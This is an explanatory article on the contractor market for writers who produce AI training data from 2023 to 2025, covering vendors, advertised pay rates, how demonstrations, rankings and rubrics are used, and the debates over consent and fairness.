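# Paying creative workers to produce AI training data: the contractor postings of 2023 to 2025 and their working conditions

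## How AI developers buy writing and judgement from people

Since 2023, poets, novelists, journalists, translators, actors, artists and screenwriters have worked as freelancers producing training data, which is the text, images, sound, video and human judgements from which an AI model learns. They write stories and scripts for a model to imitate, compare and correct the model's attempts, and describe what a good attempt would contain. Most of them work through a data vendor, a firm that recruits people to make or grade training data and sells the result to developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The vendor usually hires them as contractors, who are self-employed, earn by the hour or the task, and lack an employee's protections.

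The first postings to draw wide notice, in 2023, sought poets and fiction writers. The business of selling such work to AI developers has since become large. Mercor, one of the vendors, passed $2 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (2026).

### From the order to the model

Suppose a developer finds its chatbot's short fiction flat. It orders several thousand new stories from a vendor and specifies the lengths, the genres and the faults to avoid. The vendor turns the order into a project with a codename and written instructions, then looks for writers, often under a different name. Scale AI recruits through Outlier, a platform started in 2023. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reported that Outlier pays workers by the hour to label data, draft test prompts and grade a model's answers.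 Surge AI owns a similar brand, Data Annotation, according to the Wikipedia entry *Surge AI*.

Sometimes a separate recruiter advertises the vendor's jobs. The journalist Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*. One of them, a former freelance journalist, clicked on a LinkedIn posting from Crossing Hurdles for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her on camera.

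A writer who passes the vendor's selection process signs a contract and opens the task. The task might be to write a story of about 1,000 words in which two sisters sell their late father's boat, narrated by the younger sister, who is angry but never says so. The writer spends a few hours on it. A reviewer, often another contractor, then checks the story against the instructions and accepts it, fixes it or sends it back. The vendor delivers the accepted stories in batches, and the developer's engineers use them in a training run.

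Writers seldom learn which model their stories help train. On the projects Dzieza describes, managers spoke only of "the client", and contracts barred workers who discovered the client's name from telling even their colleagues.

### Demonstrations

The story about the boat is a demonstration: an answer, story or script that a person writes for a model to imitate. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on a demonstration adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens the writer actually chose become more probable. In symbols, the training raises the sum

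log p(w₁ | prompt) + log p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) + log p(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive tokens of the story. Developers have no use for a model that recites the boat story. Over thousands of examples they want it to pick up habits, such as how a scene opens or how much a narrator leaves out. In its basic form, though, the method treats every token as equally right. A cliché in the middle of the story gets the same reinforcement as its best sentence, which gives a developer a reason to pay for a good writer.

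### Preference rankings

A preference ranking is a person's judgement of which of several model outputs is best. Making one takes less time than writing a story. The contractor reads two versions the model produced from the same prompt and picks one, sometimes adding a line of explanation.

Engineers use many such choices to train a scoring model, which gives any output a number. The usual formula ties the numbers to the choices through the logistic function:

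P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gave to the person's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

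The developer then has the chatbot write new outputs, rates them with the scoring model, and adjusts the chatbot so that highly rated outputs become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No person needs to read the new outputs, because the scoring model rates them in place of the contractors.

The method suits fiction less well than questions of fact, because readers who disagree about a short story may have different tastes rather than be mistaken. If 73 of 100 readers prefer version A, a score gap of 1.0 fits their choices perfectly, and the training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, since a single score can't represent any difference in taste among the other 27.

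### Rubrics

Dzieza reports that around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that this kind of grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were still too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, so a model can fail and try again without a human judge. *Open Rubric System*, a 2026 paper on reward methods, contrasts checkable tasks such as code and mathematics with open-ended ones, for which researchers have turned to rubrics.

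A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a model's answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives writing as an example of where rubrics are useful, because the quality of writing is either subjective or depends on several requirements at once, and cannot be settled by comparison with a single correct answer. A list of smaller questions is easier to mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which dealt with medicine and science, used a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each prompt, weighted by importance.

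For the boat story, a contractor might write four items: the story stays with the younger sister's point of view (5 points), her anger comes through without being named (5), the sisters speak differently from each other (3), and the length is between 900 and 1,100 words (2). A version that fails only the second item earns 10 of 15 points, a reward of 0.67. A version that fails only on length, at 1,400 words, earns 13 points, a reward of 0.87, and reinforcement learning makes writing like it more likely. *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, computes its reward similarly, dividing the sum of the item scores by the maximum.

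In training, another AI model can use one contractor's rubric to grade thousands of attempts. Dzieza found that some people write rubrics and others grade the rubrics. Still others write the "golden output", an ideal answer that meets the rubric, or explain each step they took to reach it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

A story can satisfy all four items and still be dull, because the reward covers only what the contractor thought to list and the marking model can recognise. Developers can also get criteria more cheaply from models than from people. *Rubrics as Rewards* used OpenAI's models to write rubrics from reference answers, because rubrics by human annotators were scarce, and *Writer-R1* trained a small model to generate rubrics for writing. These methods weaken the case for paying someone to draft a checklist from scratch, but less so where the reference answer itself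 has to come from a person who can do the job.

### Why demand moved towards writers and graduates

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the trade consisted of crowd annotation, in which vendors spread short, standardised labelling tasks over many interchangeable workers, usually at low pay. A worker might draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. The buyer could give the same photograph to three people and keep the answer that two of them agreed on. This method does not work for short stories, and the quality of a text written for a model to imitate depends on the person who wrote it.

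According to *Surge AI*, dissatisfaction with crowd labels led Edwin Chen to found that company in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. As models improved, judging their writing took more skill. Most literate people can choose between a clumsy paragraph and a decent one, but choosing between two polished paragraphs, or explaining in writing why one is better, takes a more practised reader. Dzieza found that some developers want rubrics only for prompts that their current model fails on. Workers call these prompts "stumpers", and they get harder to find with each new model.

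Vendors recruit in two pay tiers, generalists and experts. Generalists must write fluently but need no specialism, while experts qualify with a degree or a professional record. According to Dzieza, Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 graduates, and Surge AI advertises platinum recording artists.

Applicants were plentiful. In August 2025 the job-search platform Handshake counted over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per posting. That same year it began placing its users in AI training work. Several of the writers and film workers in Dzieza's feature had lost their earlier jobs to the kind of software they were now training.

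Vendors forbid these contractors to use AI for the work because they sell verified human expertise, and because models trained on the output of other models gradually get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The ban seems inconsistent with the machine-written rubrics. It probably applies most strictly to demonstrations, where the human text is the whole product.

### Commissioned, scraped and licensed text

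Developers got most of their text by scraping or licensing existing work. Scraping means copying material such as web pages and books, usually without asking or paying the author. It supplies the huge volumes of text from which a model first learns language. Authors and developers dispute whether scraping is legal, in the United States mainly under the doctrine of fair use. Under a licence, the developer pays a publisher or other rights holder to use work on agreed terms, and the author's share depends on the author's contract with the publisher.

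Commissioned text is written to a developer's order. The writer is paid for time or by the task, regardless of what the text is later worth, and typically signs away the rights. The text has no byline and no readers in the ordinary sense.

Commissioned writing appeals to developers because it can come with material that a published novel lacks, such as the prompt it answers and a worse version for comparison. Developers can also request stories that target a model's known weakness, and order rankings or a rubric to match. Commissioning avoids a copyright dispute over the new story, but not over any scraped books the same model may have learned from earlier.

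### The main vendors in 2026

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its co-founder Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Forbes estimates that each of its three founders owns about 21%, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026).

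Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, while Dzieza gives the company's figure for those working in a week as around 30,000. Weinberg and Hornstein reported on financial documents in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A Chinese summary of their article by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If 30,000 people worked each week throughout that period, they were paid an average of about $525 a week each, but that average includes doctors and lawyers as well as screenwriters.

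Scale AI, the owner of Outlier, was valued at $29 billion when Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake for $14.3 billion, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 in *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The company is moving away from its original business. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, wrote in July that its applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December, Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading AI developers, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

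Surge AI took in $1.4 billion in 2025, and Edwin Chen owns 75% of the company, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. The company's value is less certain. Moreau reports up to $30 billion, based on talks about a first outside investment, while Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives $25 billion. The same article reports a value of $2.2 billion for Turing, which also hires professionals to train models. Appen, an older Australian company, recruits through a platform called CrowdGen.

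### Advertised rate and effective hourly pay

The hourly figure in a posting is the advertised rate. It covers the hours that the vendor agrees to count. A contractor may also spend time on an unpaid entrance test, on instructions, or at the desk waiting for a task to appear. Effective hourly pay takes in all of it:

effective hourly pay = total earnings / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

In a hypothetical case, a novelist accepts an offer of $40 an hour and bills 12 hours, earning $480. She also spends three unpaid hours on a test and two on the guidelines before the project, and one waiting at her screen during it. Her effective pay for all 18 hours is $26.67 an hour. If the project had lasted 120 paid hours with the same six unpaid ones, she would have earned $38.10 an hour. Short projects therefore reduce effective pay more than long ones, since each new project can bring its own test and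 guidelines.

Waiting counts as unpaid work only when it keeps the contractor from doing other things. A week without tasks, when she is free to do something else, lowers her monthly income but not her effective hourly pay.

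## The 2023 postings for poets and fiction writers

In September 2023 Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported that suppliers of the largest AI developers were recruiting poets. *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets* (Pam, 2023) reproduces the opening of that report, which describes advertisements from Scale AI, Appen and other vendors for poets, novelists, playwrights, and writers with a master's degree or doctorate. Dozens more asked for general annotators with a humanities degree or years of literary work. Some advertisements sought writers of Hindi or Japanese, and others sought writers of languages with little text on the internet.

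Copies of many of these advertisements are still on job boards. Scale AI wrote most of its advertisements from one template. The sample tasks hardly change from one to the next, but the pay ranges from about $3 to $50 an hour.

### One list of tasks

Scale AI's *AI Training for Poetry Writing* gives three examples of projects: ranking several responses from a model, writing a short story on a given topic as a demonstration, and judging whether a piece of AI-written text is factually accurate. None of the examples involves a poem, although Scale AI wanted people with professional experience of writing poetry. Applicants also had to live in the United States.

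Scale AI paid by the task and described the pay as equivalent to $25 an hour. That figure depends on its own estimate of how long a task takes. If Scale AI priced a task at $12.50, assuming it would take half an hour, a poet who needed 50 minutes would earn $15 an hour.

The same three tasks appear in Scale AI's *AI Training for Creative Writers (English, Japanese & Hindi)*, which the business news site Quartz dates to May 2023. Applicants needed a master's degree or doctorate in any subject and professional writing experience, and had to live in the United States, Japan or India. The pay was $25 to $50 an hour, depending on education and experience.

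Scale AI's *AI Training for Turkish Writers* offered $3.24 to $4.51 an hour for the same list. It was open to residents of Turkey and to people who had lived there for at least two years. Scale AI named preferred backgrounds, such as translation, a humanities degree or journalism, but added, "These are not must-have qualifications!"

The Turkish advertisement is also inconsistent about working hours. Scale AI told applicants that hours were flexible and that they could work whenever suited them. Three lines later it required at least 20 hours a week, without promising to have that much work available. Such a requirement can matter legally, because control over a worker's hours is one sign of employment. At the advertised rate, 20 hours of work would pay between $65 and $90.

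On the job board Wellfound, Scale AI's posting shows the rate for Turkish writers above a list of the company's staff benefits, including health insurance, a retirement plan, parental leave and free meals. Wellfound attaches this list to Scale AI's postings as part of the company profile, but the Turkish writers would have contracted with an affiliate called Smart Ecosystem.

Scale AI reused the template for other languages. On Wellfound it posted *AI Training for Japanese Writers*, *AI Training for Korean Writers* and *AI Training for Russian Writers*. Other boards carried *AI Training for Thai Writers* and, in March 2024, *AI Training for Gujarati Writing Experts*. All five list the short story as a sample task.

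| Posting | Who could apply | Hourly pay | Minimum week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry Writing | US residents with professional experience | $25, paid by the task | none stated |
| Creative Writers | Professional writers with a master's or doctorate, in the US, Japan or India | $25–$50 | none stated |
| Turkish Writers | Residents of Turkey, or two years' past residence | $3.24–$4.51 | 20 hours |
| Thai Writers | Worldwide, with a link to Thailand preferred | $5–$8 in Thailand, $14–$21 in the US | 20 hours |
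| Gujarati Writing Experts | Worldwide | $8 | 20 hours |
| Korean Writers | Worldwide | $13.50 | none stated |
| Japanese Writers | Worldwide | $13.98 | none stated |
| Russian Writers | Worldwide, US preferred | from $17.47 | 20 hours |

### What the pay gap follows

The poetry rate is 5.5 to 7.7 times the Turkish rate, and the $50 ceiling for creative writers is 11 to 15 times as high as the Turkish rate. Country, language, credentials and the client's needs could all contribute to these gaps, and the postings make it possible to roughly separate the effects of some of them.

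The Thai advertisement provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how a writer's location affected pay. For the same tasks in the same language, with the same preferred qualifications, Scale AI offered $5 to $8 to residents of Thailand and $14 to $21, about 2.7 times as much, to residents of the United States.

Language seems to have mattered much less. Second versions of Scale AI's *AI Training for Japanese Writers* and *AI Training for Korean Writers* both offer US residents $14.88 to $21.96, nearly the same range that Thai writers in the United States could expect. Rates were similar where Scale AI preferred but did not require US applicants. Smart Ecosystem's *Remote AI Training for Yoruba Writers* offers $12.50 to $15, and another Scale AI posting offers up to $17. Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba differ enormously in how much published text and how many trained writers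 they have. If scarcity set the price, rates within the same country should differ more.

Quartz interpreted the figures differently, reporting that pay on Remotasks, a site for small online jobs, varied by language. It contrasted $3.24 to $4.51 for Turkish with $15.50 for Catalan. But most Catalan writers live in Spain, where wages are higher than in Turkey, so the difference may again be due to country rather than language. These figures also come from the same vendor, since Remotasks was Scale AI's own platform. Its Turkish rate exactly matches the one in the other advertisement.

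Country alone cannot explain the differences in pay, though. A Hindi writer in India with a master's degree and a professional record could apply for work at $25 to $50 an hour, and the bottom of that range matched the American poets' pay. Scale AI's posting for Gujarati, another Indian language, offered $8 to anyone in the world. Rest of World found a rate of $1.43 an hour for standard data workers in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in southern India. The range for creative writers is more than 17 times that rate at the bottom and 35 times at the top. Scale AI warned in the Thai posting that rates would vary by country, but for creative writers it mentioned only education and experience. Indian applicants may still have received offers near the lower end.

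For Japanese-language work, Rest of World contrasted $13.98 an hour for a standard data worker with up to $50 for an expert poet, book editor or creative writer. Scale AI also asked for short stories in its $13.98 advertisement. The jobs differed most clearly in their entry requirements. A degree or writing experience was welcome but optional at $13.98 an hour, while both were compulsory at $25 to $50.

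The requirement is a poor measure of literary skill. A chemist with a doctorate and some paid journalism could qualify for the higher range, but a prize-winning novelist without a master's degree could not. Scale AI also offered $50 an hour to people with doctorates in mathematics, the sciences or engineering, for projects of at least three weeks. The top rate for creative writers may therefore have been the company's usual rate for people with doctorates.

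The effect of a client's needs on pay is harder to see. A developer with a deadline for Hindi stories may pay more one month than the next, and an advertisement would not show this. *Fluent in Telugu?*, a 2026 recruitment page for Scale AI's later platform, Outlier, does list "project need" among the reasons pay differs, along with expertise, skills tests and location. It offers up to $7.50 an hour in India, about five times what Rest of World found in 2023, with lower rates for some stages such as a project's initial onboarding. The tasks still include a short story. According to the page, there is no weekly minimum and most people work five to ten hours a week.

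### The vendors' reasons

An Appen spokesperson told Rest of World that creative writers had "a unique expertise" for making training data for poetry, song lyrics and narrative, according to DailyAI's *Companies are hiring creative writers to train AI models* (2023). Scale AI's spokesperson said more generally that human involvement was critical to developing safe and accurate AI. Neither statement explains why the same list of tasks pays so differently.

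Outside observers offered more specific explanations. DailyAI pointed out that a developer who wants a model to write poems in a language such as Tamil has less published material to scrape than one working in English. Techdirt's *Silicon Valley Starts Hiring Poets To Fix Shitty Writing By Undercooked “AI”* cited an experiment in which ChatGPT saw 17 example poems and still could not write in the style of Walt Whitman. It kept producing conventional stanzas even when explicitly told not to. Techdirt added that the problem was worse in languages other than English, which made people who write in them more valuable for the time being.

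Dan Brown, who researches computational creativity at the University of Waterloo, suggested to Rest of World that prestige was also a motive. A product that can imitate Victor Hugo gains a kind of credibility that one generating tabloid headlines in French does not. This would explain the interest in poetry, which has a small commercial market.

The reasons do not fit some of the advertisements well. In its posting *Creative Writing Expert*, Appen invited poets and storytellers to join a pool from which it might later choose people for projects. The sample tasks were to rank a model's responses, correct them, check their facts and explain how to solve a problem step by step. None involved a poem, lyric or story. The pool was open to students and retired professionals, and Appen did not state a rate of pay.

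Scale AI also dropped the short story from one version of its own advertisement for English. Its *AI Training for Creative Writers* offers US applicants with a bachelor's degree $25.22 an hour to write and answer questions in their field, rank responses and assess accuracy. Applicants therefore could not assume that a job advertised to creative writers involved creative writing. The posting also promises colleagues who share a passion for "AI and Health and Wellness", evidently a leftover from a posting for a different profession.

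### What the advertisements leave out

A job advertisement is good evidence of what a vendor offered and whom it would consider, but not of how many people it hired, how many hours they got, or whether anyone received the top of the advertised pay range. Scale AI reposted some of the listings, which could mean that demand was high or that few suitable people applied. Evidence of hours and earnings has to come from workers' own accounts, such as those Turkish translators gave later.

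DailyAI noted that the postings also did not identify the developer behind the hiring, although the vendors' customers included Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Scale AI's standard company description lists OpenAI and Meta alongside the carmaker GM and Airbnb, so an applicant could not tell whose model the stories were for.

The terms of the Japanese posting are unclear because its English and Japanese texts differ. The English text offers $13.98 an hour to applicants anywhere in the world. The Japanese text offers pay by the task, equivalent to about $12 to $15 an hour, and requires applicants to live in Japan, the District of Columbia or one of 37 listed US states. The list omits California and New York, where many writers live, and Scale AI gives no reason. In the other version of the posting, Scale AI raised the English figure to $14.88 to $21.96 for US residents but left the Japanese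 text unchanged.

Not all the advertisements carry dates. Quartz confirms that the Turkish rate was on offer in September 2023, and Rest of World confirms the same for the lower Japanese rate, but the Thai posting could be some months earlier or later. This does not affect the comparison between Thailand and the United States, because Scale AI made both offers in one advertisement, but it makes comparisons across languages less reliable.

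### Strikebreakers

In *AI data training companies like Scale AI are hiring poets*, Bjarnason (2023) responded to Rest of World's report with one word, "Scabs." Bjarnason is a web developer in Iceland who writes about digital publishing. The insult, for people who take the jobs of striking workers, had some relevance because Hollywood's screenwriters and actors were on strike that month, partly over AI.

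Poets and novelists were not on strike, however, and could hardly have been, because most are freelancers, who lack the right to bargain collectively, as Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024) point out in *Precarity and Solidarity*. Brown is the researcher who talked to Rest of World about prestige. In May 2024 the three surveyed 137 people who had earned money from prose fiction, using an online questionnaire with space for long answers. They then closely analysed the answers of 16 writers who were both queer and disabled, two groups heavily overrepresented in the sample.

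The survey describes how writers, who cannot strike, boycott AI instead. Some demand contract terms that keep AI away from their own books. Others refuse to work with publishers that have used AI for any author's cover or translation, or give up word processors and social networks with AI features. The strictest cut ties with anyone who isn't also boycotting the technology. By that last standard, a poet who trains a model for $25 an hour has plainly broken the boycott. But nobody voted for the boycott, and it has no agreed terms or strike fund, so a writer who needs the money has less obligation to honor it than a union member has to honor a strike.

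Half of the surveyed writers earned $1,500 or less a year from writing. At the poetry posting's rate of $25 an hour, a contractor would earn $1,500 in 60 hours. According to Lamb and colleagues, science fiction magazines consider about eight cents a word a professional rate, which comes to $80 for a 1,000-word story. Earning $80 takes a little over three hours at $25 an hour and nearly 18 hours at the best Turkish rate. A magazine buys limited rights and leaves the author the copyright, while a data vendor typically takes all rights. But a magazine may reject the story and pay nothing.

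In a related criticism, Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology, argued in *AI data training companies like Scale AI are hiring poets* that vendors hired these poets "to eliminate the possibility of being paid for their own work". This is right only if writers lose paid work to models and the commissioned text contributes to that loss.

Some evidence suggests that models take work from writers. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 creative workers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, including a freelance writer in Germany who said that clients now ordered far less from her than a couple of years before. Models have also harmed short-story magazines, through the number of stories they produce rather than the quality. Lamb and colleagues describe how *Clarkesworld*, a leading science fiction magazine, closed to submissions for a time in early 2023 because it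 was receiving so many machine-written stories. Its editor rated them among the worst the magazine had ever received.

The contribution of commissioned text is much less certain. The German freelancer lost clients to models that had learned mainly from scraped text, and no one has measured how much a few thousand purchased stories add. Better stories could make the magazines' problem worse, since an editor can reject a bad submission quickly but has to read a competent one. Werdmuller's argument is therefore plausible as a prediction about the whole trade, but weaker as a charge against an individual poet, whose refusal would change very little unless thousands of others refused too.

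Techdirt blamed employers. It expected that human expertise would command a premium only for a while, and that media companies would use AI against their own staff regardless of the quality of the output. On that view, whether a poet takes the work makes little difference to what writers will earn.

### Whether paying answers the objection to scraping

Quartz grudgingly defended the postings as "at least a more honest way" to obtain literary expertise than using Books3, a collection of more than 190,000 pirated e-books on which companies had trained language models. That month, 17 writers, including George R. R. Martin, sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books without permission, and another group that included Michael Chabon sued Meta.

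Authors' own demands support the defence. *FicSim* (2025), a paper on comparing long works of fiction, reports that 96% of authors in a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, opposed the use of their work for AI training without explicit consent. Unlike the authors whose books were in Books3, a poet who answers Scale AI's advertisement knows that the purpose is to make models better writers, chooses to take part and gets paid.

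Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers to test the usual formula for fair treatment: consent, credit and compensation. Eight of the interviewees were freelancers. All wanted payment if a model learned from their work, and almost all wanted to be asked for permission. The interviews dealt with work made for other purposes, so applying the findings to text written expressly for training requires inference.

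Much of what they found favours the commissions. Interviewees objected less to training on work they had made for an employer or client than to training on their personal projects. One product designer would not really care about work designs but "would be mad" if a company trained on the private ones. A creative writer in South Africa said that once someone had paid for her work, she felt it was theirs and did not mind its use for training. A story written to a vendor's specification is closer to client work than to a personal project, and a poet who takes such a commission can keep the poems that matter to her out of it.

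Contractors may also mind the lack of a byline less than expected. Some interviewees wanted credit, but others preferred anonymity. A few thought their names were too obscure to matter, and some feared being associated with what users might make the model produce, such as far-right propaganda.

These arrangements are weak on consent. Interviewees wanted to know how a company would use their work and how long it would keep it. Scale AI's advertisements state the general purpose but leave out the client, the model and the period of use. The South African writer also had reservations about the day when a model could write a novel that didn't sound computer-generated. A programmer said he was comfortable with training only while the tools were too weak to threaten his job. Kyi and colleagues concluded that companies should ask for consent again as the technology advances. A contractor who sold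 a story outright in 2023 has no chance to reconsider, although the models of 2026 are far more capable than those she agreed to help train.

Consent also means little when refusing is too hard. Several employees told Kyi and colleagues that they could not realistically say no to their companies, and the researchers extended the point to anyone who faces scarce work and falling pay. It applies to some postings more than others, since a tenured professor in Tokyo can ignore an offer of $50 an hour more easily than a novelist living on $1,500 a year can ignore one of $25. The low Turkish rate raises a different doubt, because it may reflect how few alternatives the writers had. Hardship strengthens the case for better terms, but it does not make every agreement worthless, since otherwise no poor writer could validly accept a commission.

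*FicSim* shows how much more thorough a consent process can be when there is no rush. The researchers wanted to use stories from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. They wrote to each writer, explained the project, supplied a consent form and let people withdraw at any time. After consulting members of fan communities, they also promised not to train models on the stories and required the same promise from other researchers who wanted the data. A vendor could copy the explanations and the form, but it could not easily offer withdrawal, because a developer cannot simply remove one story from a finished model. Nor could it promise that the stories would not be used for training.

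Even perfect consent would cover only the poet who gives it. If the model later competes with other poets, they bear the loss without having agreed to anything, and authors whose books were in Books3 get nothing from her fee. This is why payment satisfies some objectors but not others. Lamb and colleagues found that almost all of their 16 writers thought companies should not train on creative work without consent and compensation, but many also thought that machines should not write fiction at all. For them, a story is valuable because someone meant to communicate something, a quality that several called "soul".

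The survey appeared after HarperCollins had struck a deal that let non-fiction authors opt in to AI training for a fee of several thousand dollars, shared between author and publisher. Lamb and colleagues cautiously approved of such arrangements but suspected that most of the writers they had surveyed would refuse one, even for a considerable sum. The survey did not put such an offer to respondents, and it recruited them largely through Bluesky, where hostility to AI is high. If the researchers are right, Quartz's defence persuades writers whose complaint was theft but barely addresses the objection of those who don't want AI to improve.

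## Research teams that published what they paid writers

The advertisements of 2023 gave a rate and a few sample tasks, but little information about what happened after a writer applied. Researchers who hire writers usually publish the selection process, the instructions and the pay, and often the finished text. Their projects are small, however, and their pay may not be typical of the trade.

### Summaries and mutual review

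For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) at New York University hired seven undergraduates and 11 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork to summarise short stories. The team needed the summaries to train and test summarising software. Researchers had usually scraped summaries for this purpose from the web, with poor results. In one well-known collection, 30–50% of the summaries made claims that the source article did not support.

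The research team avoided Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-annotation site, because it is hard to get good work on long, detailed tasks there. Before writing, a summariser had to read 3,000 to 6,000 words of old science fiction, which took 20 to 40 minutes. Upwork applicants did a practice task as part of a paid interview, and the team hired the best third. The team told all the writers it would release their work publicly for use in AI development.

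For each story, one writer set four questions that drew on several parts of the plot. That writer and three others then answered them, along with a fifth question asking for the plot as a whole. This spread each writer's reading time over five answers. Each writer then reviewed the other three writers' answers, which went quickly because the reviewer already knew the story. Reviewers marked errors, ranked the answers and suggested improvements, and the team passed the suggestions on between batches.

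For each story, Upwork writers earned $13 for the writing task and $8 for the review, plus bonuses. The top-ranked answer to a question earned a bonus of $2.50 and the lowest 50 cents, and these bonuses averaged $6.25 per story. When reviewing, writers earned another 50 cents each time they agreed with the combined ranking about which of two answers was better, which averaged $5.57 per story. Total pay averaged about $33 per story. Writers reported spending 40 to 120 minutes on the writing and 20 to 30 on the review, so effective hourly pay ran from about $13 for the slowest to $33 for the fastest. The students got a flat $20 an hour because their employment contracts ruled out bonuses.

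The reviewing bonus suits summaries because they can be wrong or incomplete, but for fiction it would pay reviewers to guess the majority's taste. The scheme worked well for summaries. The team got 2,000 of them at about $6 each, and human judges rated them significantly better than summaries from the best models of the time. The usual automatic scores matched human judgements of quality very poorly, so the team could not have replaced the judges with software.

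### Edits as training data

In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) found that many people who signed up for creative work on Upwork were content writers with little experience of fiction, and that the quality varied widely. So they recruited through the mailing lists of MFA programmes, the American master's degrees in creative writing. Seventeen students wrote 30 stories with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They earned $90 for each three-hour story, and a $50 bonus for writing two. Before the bonus, this was $30 an hour, $5 more than the rate in Scale AI's poetry advertisement.

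The students complained of the model's clichés, predictable endings and lack of subtext. For a later paper, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired writers to fix such faults. Eight writers first marked up sample paragraphs, and the researchers grouped their 50 labels into seven categories, including cliché, purple prose and unnecessary exposition. Then 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by three models, making about eight changes in each. They earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, or $4 a paragraph. A batch typically took three hours, so they made about $33 an hour. At that rate, the whole collection cost roughly $4,200.

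Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. In one, they all thought a model's description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" was bad, but each changed it differently. The first cut it to "The numbers stared back", the second replaced the riddle with a new image, and the third deleted the phrase.

The edited paragraph counts as better than the original, so each edit produces a preference ranking that can train a scoring model like any other comparison. In an ordinary ranking, a writer may have to choose between two equally clichéd versions. Editing avoids this problem because the two versions differ only where the writer saw something to fix. The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for the unedited text was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers had to put the scores on a common scale.

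To test whether the edits helped, the researchers paid 12 of the same writers $35 an hour to rank three versions of a paragraph: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a model. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had worked on. The writers ranked the writer-edited version first 65% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the original last 60% of the time. But they had all learned the same seven categories of fault, so the result is stronger evidence about what trained writers prefer than about what the public would.

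Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a scoring model on 1,000 pairs from an enlarged version of the collection of edits. The pairs would have cost about $4,000 at the earlier rate. Each pair gave four training examples: the comparison in both orders, and the score of each paragraph. They tested the model on 4,729 existing judgements of writing quality, and it picked the preferred text 74% of the time. GPT-4o, a far larger model, picked it 41% of the time without examples, which is below chance, and did particularly badly when one text was human and the other machine-written.

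The researchers also used the edits as examples to train language models to find a weak phrase, rewrite it and insert the new wording. For each draft, a model produced 20 edited versions and the scoring model chose the best. Nine writers, paid $100 for every ten sets of three versions they ranked, gave the chosen version an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a randomly picked edit and 2.26 for the first draft.

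The scoring model did not learn to recognise very good human prose from edited machine text, so the researchers added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. A developer who buys only edits would also lack examples at the top of the scale.

### Writers against models trained on authors' books

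In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (October 2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared hired writers directly with AI models. They paid 28 writers from leading American programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a celebrated author. Three writers imitated each of the 50 authors, who included Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content the imitation had to cover. There was no time limit, so the hourly rate depended on how long a passage took. It would be $37.50 for someone who took two hours and $15 for someone who took five.

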